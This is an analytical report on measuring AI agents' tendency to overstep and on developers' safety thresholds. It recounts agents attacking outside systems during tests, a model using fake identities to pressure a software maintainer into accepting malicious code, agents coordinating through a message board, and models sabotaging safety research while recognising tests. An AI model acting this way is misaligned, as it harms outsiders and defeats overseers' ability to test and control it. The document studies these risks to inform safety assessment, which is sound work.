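AISI relied on its agents' propensity to leave outsiders alone without being told to. It gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that instructions to leave outsiders alone had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI carried out 122 runs on two simulated networks with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

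In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent had also mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

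### Whether the test conditions explain the behaviour

A reassuring interpretation is that the models hacked in pursuit of a score because people had told them to hack and switched off the safeguards. The organisations' explanations partly support this. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests and says the main model was a research prototype it didn't intend to release. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding rather than any deliberate attempt to escape, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026). METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

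People who hold the more worrying interpretation accept nearly all of this, but they think a system can cause harm without wanting to escape or hurt anyone, if it pursues a goal past the limits people set. AISI sees its own incident this way, as a case where the agent was trying to complete its task and began deceiving along the way without being told to. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether this could happen outside a hacking test than about what happened.

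Several findings suggest that agents could also overstep in tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's first precursor occurred in May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files. It tried to get past the block on internet access and failed. Many ordinary office tasks also turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a password has expired. At AISI, a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

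"Pursuing the score" also doesn't fully describe the Hugging Face agents' behavior. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, though many of these believed they had little chance left because they had already looked at the answer. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they still worked for the group. Similarly, OpenAI describes persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. Developers train agents to cooperate and persist because customers want both, so released models probably have these traits too.

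Some evidence also weighs against the worst interpretations. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But Mythos 5 did use social engineering in AISI's test, so an assessor can't assume that one model will respect a limit because another does.

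The evidence on motive also has weaknesses. METR worked at OpenAI for six days, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could redact the report. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the agents had run on that model. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what an assessor most needs to know. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

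On balance, the reassuring interpretation is a reasonable explanation for why the incidents took the form of hacking. It gives much less reason to expect that an agent with a different goal and enough access will stay within its limits when it meets an obstacle.

### What a clean record can show

An assessor can measure how often an agent oversteps by giving it many opportunities and counting the times it does. But an agent that oversteps far too rarely for a test to detect can still cause a lot of harm in use.

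If an agent oversteps with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. In a million deployments that offer the same opportunity, up to about 30,000 could then go wrong. To lower the limit to one failure per million deployments, the assessor would need about three million clean runs. A million clean deployments would lower it to about three per million.

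Anthropic's review involved rates of this size. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an assessor who sampled 100 runs would see no events 99.6 per cent of the time, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

In AISI's incident, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. With so few runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent for the group. That is higher than Sol's observed rate of about 3 per cent (one run in 35), so these results don't show that the five models behave any better than Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, which is too many to attribute to chance in a safe model.

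The rule assumes that runs are independent, but in the summer's incidents they were not. Some of AISI's agents used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. At OpenAI, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Agents tested one at a time would have had no board to find, however many tests the assessor ran. When agents can communicate, assessors need to test them as a group, and a thousand agents that share a system may count as only one trial.

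A clean record also counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed an event. If monitors catch only half of all events, the upper limit on the event rate after 100 apparently clean runs doubles to about 6 per cent. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents using an internal service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### Models that recognise tests

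A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognises 80 of 100 test runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other 20 provide information about how it would behave in use. If no misbehaviour appears in any run, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is therefore about 3/20, or 15 per cent, instead of 3 per cent. The assessor usually doesn't know how many runs the model recognised, so can't correct the limit.

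AISI may have encountered this when it tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a secondary account, Mythos Preview sabotaged the research in 7 per cent of the cases in which it continued existing work, and other models did so in 0 to 4 per cent. The researchers warned that the true rates could be higher because the models are good at recognising tests. When Mythos Preview did sabotage research, its written reasoning usually didn't match its actions. This is a reason for caution about METR's findings on motive, which come largely from such reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise calls for ways to check a model's alignment that go beyond reading its reasoning.

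An agent's belief that it is in a fictional exercise can also raise the measured rate, because the agent may do things it would avoid if it knew that real people were involved. AISI can't say how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real. If it didn't understand this, the case is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly deceive someone, but still good evidence of danger, because an agent in ordinary use could make the same mistake.

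### Why measured rates differ so much

On 28 September, AISI reported on a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and every target simulated. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others install. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

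By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The percentages in the first row of the table assume that both models did the same number of tasks.

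| Test | What counted as an event | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks | A serious flag | 73 (0.13%) | 34 (0.06%) |
| AISI's July runs on the live internet | A run with an unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | No figure |
| AISI's simulated attack test | A completed attack that nobody requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol's rate is nearly 50 times as high in the last row as in the first, though the rates aren't strictly comparable because the events differ. Propensity depends on the task, the instructions, the tools and the obstacles, so neither model has a single propensity that an assessor could put into the formula.

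Both rankings could be right, because Astra might behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse under pressure. Most of OpenAI's simulated tasks presumably gave the model little reason to overstep, while AISI's test put it in a hacking exercise. But even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for login details more often than Sol did.

AISI's figures also combine propensity with capability, because they include only completed attacks. Suppose each model attempted the attack in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, the completion rates would be 6.3 and 29.1 per cent, almost exactly the published ones, even though the models were equally likely to attempt the attack. The attempt rates might also differ. Completions are the right measure for predicting harm from these models as they are now. An assessor needs to count attempts separately,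 including failed ones, to predict what the next, more skilled model will do.

How often an agent oversteps can depend as much on the mix of tasks as on the model. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 per cent of impossible tasks and 0.1 per cent of possible ones. Its overall rate is 3.6 per cent if 35 per cent of the tasks are impossible, as in ExploitGym, but 0.2 per cent if only 1 per cent are. An average from one mix is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. The assessor should report the rate for each condition and estimate how often that condition will occur in deployment. Where that estimate is poor, it is safer to use the highest rate found under any condition that users could plausibly create.

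Explicit instructions are one condition worth varying, because they take almost no effort to add. They may well help, and AISI had given none about leaving outsiders alone. But OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get round clear instructions about the permitted method, so an assessor has to test whether an agent still follows an instruction when doing so prevents it from completing its task.

These estimates of propensity are too uncertain to support an assessment on their own. A low measured rate is still useful alongside strict limits on access, because a barrier has fewer chances to fail if the agent rarely tries to get through it. AISI relied on good behaviour in July but now says that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

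## Setting thresholds for autonomy

Developers have to decide when a model needs safeguards against the model itself as well as against its users, even though they may have only a rough idea of how often their agents will overstep. They usually express that decision as a threshold. A threshold for autonomy is hard to define because autonomy lets other harms happen without a person involved, rather than being a harm in itself, and because it depends on the deployment as well as the model.

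### How OpenAI divided "model autonomy"

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December of that year tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI divided model autonomy into three:

- AI self-improvement is the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.
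- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. It includes deceiving people where the plan requires that.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

Only self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy and replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

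OpenAI said it tracked self-improvement because AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly in a way that is hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. It also said that self-improvement needs different tests from long-range autonomy and replication, and that its accounts of how those two would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough to track them.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly disliked the change, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that the RepliBench results, published the same week, showed models close to replicating. RepliBench weakens the claim that replication can't be measured, but its tasks were separate and simplified, so they didn't establish a pathway to severe harm. OpenAI's position was defensible in April 2025. It is harder to defend now that agents have broken into machines and copied models onto them in tests, and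 OpenAI's own agents have attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

OpenAI's definition of replication also leaves a gap. It counts only harm that a system causes without using capabilities from the tracked categories. Hacking is a tracked capability, so OpenAI would assess an agent that hacks its way onto new machines under cybersecurity. Replication then covers only systems that spread in other ways, such as by renting computers with stolen money. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but a cybersecurity threshold measures whether a model can break in, not whether its copies could survive afterwards. If OpenAI found a model that could replicate in this sense, it plans to make replication a tracked category, which means it would write the threshold after a model had reached it.

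### When a model needs safeguards against itself

Long-range autonomy still affects OpenAI's decisions through a conditional rule. For biological and chemical weapons, the rule works like this:

1. OpenAI decides whether the model has reached High. If it hasn't, no further safeguards are required.
2. If it has, OpenAI must protect the weights and have safeguards against misuse before external release.
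3. OpenAI then considers whether the model also has long-range autonomy.
4. If it does, OpenAI must also write a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

The report can rely on one or more of five claims: the model can't carry out the harm autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, oversight would catch it, or its permissions prevent it from acting.

The rule makes sense for a model that can explain how to make a toxin but can't carry a plan through. A person would have to do that, so blocking malicious users deals with most of the danger. A model that can carry out the whole plan could cause harm without a malicious user, and blocking malicious users doesn't prevent that.

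The other two tracked categories don't fit this pattern exactly. At High, the self-improvement row requires only security controls. The cybersecurity row lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. That list doesn't mention long-range autonomy, but the risk description in the next column does. According to that description, a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

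### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The difference between those two columns mattered in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Critics read the row as requiring safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that they were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

The critics' reading is closer to the wording, since the list of safeguards contains no condition. It also doesn't make the separate rule on long-range autonomy redundant, because that rule would still add a misalignment report for the other two categories. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better. The row attributes the danger from a misaligned model to hacking skill combined with autonomy, so a model without autonomy would not pose it.

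In practice, the two readings differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's list of acceptable claims includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company can support with tests of long-range autonomy. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone. OpenAI reads the requirement as not applying until someone establishes that the model can act alone.

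That matters a great deal when nobody can measure the condition. Tracked categories have automated tests with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Long-range autonomy has no such score, and OpenAI says that some research categories need more work before it can measure them rigorously. A critic who accepted OpenAI's reading would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy without a set score to test it against. A time horizon would be relevant evidence, but the framework doesn't specify how many hours would be enough.

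Suppose the evidence gives a 30 per cent chance that a model has long-range autonomy. A rule that applies unless the developer can rule the ability out would require the safeguards, while one that applies only once the ability is established would not. OpenAI has used the first standard for biology, where it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Treating the autonomy condition the same way would be consistent.

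OpenAI also interprets its own rule. Its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but the framework gives no outside body that power.

OpenAI's later experience shows why the condition is hard to test before a model is used. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A rule that applies only after a pre-deployment test detects long-range autonomy could miss the same kinds of failure.

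The long-range autonomy condition matters less at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because the definition of that level already includes finding and developing exploits without human intervention. After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the model lacks long-range autonomy, although finding flaws unaided is not quite the same as running a whole attack.

### The promised rewrite

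A new version of the framework could settle the dispute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

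The new version does not appear to have been published as of early December, so its effect on long-range autonomy is unknown. Because of the delay, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the old framework, although the April 2025 text said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The old framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards before it can continue developing a Critical model, but does not define them.

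In late July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had studied cyberattacks, biological threats and excessive autonomy, and divided responsibility for the assessments among other teams, the Financial Times reported. The company still describes its Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. Specialists in each team may do the work just as well, but they could now miss a threat that combines hacking, replication and deception if each team examines only its own part.

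Two other OpenAI documents suggest what the rewrite might include. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses alongside the Preparedness Framework, has a risk tier for loss of control, next to those for cyber offence, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's November post on managing risk lists alignment testing and close monitoring of behaviour as protections for internal deployment in general. If the rewritten framework required those protections for internal use, OpenAI would not first have to decide whether a model had long-range autonomy.

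### Thresholds for systems that could undermine their operators

Anthropic has moved away from testing autonomy as a separate ability. In 2024 its autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it defined two levels of AI research ability. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic then had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals.

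That approach became difficult to apply within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the level out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Reaching the level was supposed to trigger a report on sabotage risk, but Anthropic had already promised to publish one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached AI R&D-4.

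The policy that Anthropic rewrote later that month, now at version 3.4, has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches it when four things are true together:

- People rely on it heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously.
- It has a moderate ability to deceive or hide what it is doing.

Together, the four conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety. Two of the conditions, reliance and access, depend on how the company uses the system, so the same model could meet the threshold at Anthropic but not in a customer's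 spreadsheet program.

None of the conditions is quantified, and "moderate" could be as contentious as "long-range". But the word "plausible" makes the threshold easier to reach than OpenAI's conditional rule, because Anthropic doesn't need to establish that the system could succeed. Reaching it also requires less of the company. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the system's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The policy recommends more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

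Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works. It covers the released Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The argument therefore relies less on safeguards, which provide only moderate protection against such misalignment, than on the models not having it. Much of the support for that must come from evidence about the models' propensities. The report acknowledges as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

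Google DeepMind has a level for situational awareness, which means working out and using relevant details of the deployment, and stealth, which means getting around basic oversight. In the September 2025 wording, a model reaches the first level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. This threshold is closer to pure capability than Anthropic's because it covers two skills and leaves out how heavily people rely on the model. An assessor can test for both skills before deployment. However, a model with both could be harmless in a deployment with no valuable access, and a model with modest stealth could still do damage where nobody checks its work.

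Google and Anthropic word their thresholds with "cannot rule out" and "plausible", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The same inconclusive evidence about a model could be enough to reach both thresholds but not to trigger OpenAI's rule as OpenAI interprets it.

The latest version of Google's framework appears to be 3.1, from April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

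### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for AI systems that speed up or take over AI research. They measure quite different things.

| Threshold | What has to happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
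| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and reports with external review |
| Google | A system can fully automate the work of a research team | Adequate safeguards before high-risk internal use |

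The difference between OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling is larger than it looks, because AI progress multiplies. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3, or 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

effective scaleup in one year = 9^s, where s is the speed-up

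The result is 81 with s = 2 and about 59,000 with s = 5. OpenAI's Critical level would therefore allow far more progress per year before it applied, though a model could also reach it by being a superhuman researcher. But the consequence is much stricter, because OpenAI has to halt development. Anthropic's earlier policy similarly set a threshold at which the company would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced that with more flexible responses in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

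Requiring the fivefold rate to last several months also delays a finding of Critical. If OpenAI took three months to confirm the rate, its models would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The other criterion for Critical, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning.

Anthropic's threshold requires progress to reach twice the higher of two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some capability index and the fastest were 12, progress would have to reach 24 points a year. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

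The rate in question is the rate of AI progress, which can differ greatly from researchers' productivity. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that staff with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet benchmark scores were rising at only 1.9 times their pre-October 2025 rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The twelvefold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may well be inflated. But even a real twelvefold gain at writing code would speed up progress much less if experiments had to wait for computing power.

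The interval extends well below and well above 2, so this measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Also, if AI was already helping significantly before October 2025, using that period as the baseline understates the acceleration relevant to Anthropic's policy.

Judgements about whether the models had crossed the threshold varied accordingly. In August Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed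 by then. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the later findings, thought it had.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Eight days before the determination, Anthropic had added to its filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

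It is sensible to let expectations inform decisions about thresholds, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but outsiders can't check such decisions. Anthropic kept some evidence, including forecasts for future models, out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

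Some of the planned safeguards were ready before the determination. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters in October, nearly three months early. That system protects against malicious users, but full logging of AI development is more relevant to the new danger, which the filing describes as processes that people may find hard to understand and control.

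A threshold based only on full automation would probably not have detected that the pace of Anthropic's research may have doubled, because people still direct the research and AI has not replaced a whole team. A measure of pace could miss growing autonomy if a chip shortage slowed progress while AI systems took over more of the decisions.

### Capability, use and access

Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs. The first is drafting press releases. The second is editing the code that trains the next model and summarising the safety tests for managers. A threshold based on capability applies equally to both jobs because the model is the same. A threshold based on use depends on how much people rely on the work, and one based on access depends on what the system can read and change.

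Capability is the best basis for a threshold when the weights might leave the developer's control, because a model keeps its capabilities wherever it runs. Developers can also test capability before deployment, as long as they have tests that the model sometimes fails. But a capability threshold can be too strict for writing press releases and too lax for work on training code, where even a model that is mediocre at sabotage could do lasting harm.

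Thresholds on use are more directly tied to the harm. They can also detect a danger that no single test would show, as Anthropic's measure of progress does. Their weakness is that reliance builds gradually. Researchers who run one agent this month and four the next pass no obvious point where they start to rely on agents "highly", and no product release prompts anyone to check. Outsiders can see even less of this reliance than of a model's test scores.

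Access is the easiest of the three to verify, since a developer can list an agent's credentials and an auditor can compare the list with the logs. It is also the easiest to reduce. But in the incidents of summer 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems that such a list would have left out. An access threshold therefore has to include the systems an agent could plausibly reach, so setting one also requires assessing the agent's capability.

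A developer could combine access and capability thresholds by requiring safeguards against misalignment for any agent able to change training code, safety evidence or its own monitoring, unless the developer could show that the agent was incapable of serious sabotage. Under this rule, OpenAI's obligations for GPT-5.3-Codex would have depended on what the model could access inside the company, and any doubt about its long-range autonomy would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

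## Deciding when an assessment must be redone

A threshold decision applies to one model with the permissions and supervision it had when the assessor examined it. A customer can change the permissions in a minute, and the developer may replace the model within weeks. After either change, the assessor has to decide which findings still hold and which tests to run again.

### Changes that can invalidate an assessment

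An assessment goes out of date when something it relied on is no longer true. If a company accepted a model's risk because the model couldn't carry out long plans, a more capable successor removes that reason. If the company accepted the risk because the model had no access to anything valuable, new credentials remove the reason, even though the weights are the same. Writing the reason down at the time helps. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

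| Event | What it changes | What to redo first |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Capability, and perhaps propensity | Capability tests, then behaviour tests |
| New tools or permissions | Opportunity, and often performance | The list of what the system can reach, and tests with the new tools |
| Less supervision | The chance that someone stops a harmful action | Any estimate that counted on a person or a monitor |
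| Longer runs | The number of chances to fail or overstep | Behaviour tests of the same length |
| Many agents at once | Scale, and the influence of agents on one another | Tests of the agents as a group |
| Released weights | Who controls the model, permanently | Tests with further training and no refusals |
| Internal use | Access to code, staff and the training of later models | Tests for sabotage, and the list of internal permissions |
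| An incident | What people know about the system | The estimate that the incident contradicts |

A more capable model can make old tests obsolete, as well as old scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment may seem realistic to one generation of models but be easily recognised as artificial by the next. Passing last year's behaviour tests may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour for the new model than it was for the old one. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so such tests seem more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one will misbehave.

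Releasing a model's weights is the one change that nobody can undo, so the assessor has to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet. If someone finds a better scaffold for a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can retest the model and restrict access. A developer that has published the weights can also retest, but can no longer control who has the model. OpenAI watches for new ways of drawing out a model's abilities and reviews its tests as new methods appear.

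After an incident, the system may be exactly as it was before, but the estimate of its risk should change, sometimes drastically. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a sandbox fails in only one run in a million, and allows a 10 per cent chance that it fails in one run in a thousand. An agent then gets out at some point in the first thousand runs. That had a 63.2 per cent chance of happening with the weak sandbox and a 0.1 per cent chance with the strong one, so

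P(weak | escape) = (0.1 × 0.632) / (0.1 × 0.632 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

One escape has raised the probability of a weak sandbox from 10 to about 99 per cent. Every other assessment that relied on the same kind of sandbox now needs review, including those at other companies. For example, Anthropic searched its own test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

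### How current rules treat these changes

Most current rules apply clearly to a stronger model. They differ over what happens when someone gives the same weights more permissions.

| Rule | When the developer has to look again | Do added permissions count if the weights are unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Before a model's first external release, and for later versions that meet a two-part test | Usually not |
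| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | For any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold without adequate safeguards | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months, and sooner for some models | Often only in the next scheduled report |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI describes it | When something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, with a check every six months | Yes, if they materially increase risk |

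Google requires a full reassessment of a later model version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A version that only writes better essays would meet the first condition but not the second, so it wouldn't need a full reassessment. Google checks for gains after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. It looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and may then run shortened versions of its threat tests.

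Both parts of the test concern capability, so a retrained version that is more willing to overstep but no more capable would not meet it. Neither would the same weights with new permissions. Google's original assessment partly addresses this, because it covers systems that people are likely to build with the model and may already have included similar tools. But testing in Google's own environment can't show what a particular customer's credentials would expose. The framework covers one change of setting, the move to high-risk use inside the company, but only for models that have reached a level for AI research or misalignment.

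OpenAI's testing rules deal with permissions more directly. They cover any significant change in deployment conditions that makes existing reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. They also cover agents used only within OpenAI, if these are a substantial advance, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

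The word "significant" is hard to apply when changes are gradual. A team that gives an agent one more permission every week may never make a change that is significant on its own, but after six months the agent has 26 permissions that the assessor never considered. The right comparison is between the current system and the version the assessor last examined, not the previous week's version.

Anthropic relies more on a fixed schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change the company makes just after that date might not appear in a scheduled report for about seven months. Anthropic publishes an analysis sooner when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly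 greater risks from misalignment or automated research, though staff may have been using the model for weeks before that determination.

Anthropic decides whether an early update is needed by comparing one model with others, so giving wider permissions to a model it has already analysed would not clearly require an early update. The next scheduled report should still cover such a change in some cases, because it has to include any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research and any noteworthy change in safeguards since the previous report.

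The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the code requires it to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. The last example covers permissions that OpenAI itself adds, but it is less clear whether it covers a customer connecting the model to a payment account.

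OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The exception for unchanged capabilities suits a chat model, but for an agent it could hide a large increase in risk, because an operator can connect an agent to a whole company network without changing its capabilities.

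A reassessment can also lead to weaker safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with poorer protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

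Reviews at fixed intervals are adequate only if no model is likely to cross a threshold between reviews. Google's alert thresholds are meant to ensure this. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how far below the critical level an alert threshold should be.

If an ability doubles every d months, a current level h grows to h × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting this equal to the threshold H and solving for t gives the time left:

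t = d × log₂(H / h)

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The number of doublings left before it reaches a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current horizon, so going from 4 hours to 16 hours takes two doublings. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but in January 2026 it estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. AISI and Anthropic later estimated about four months.

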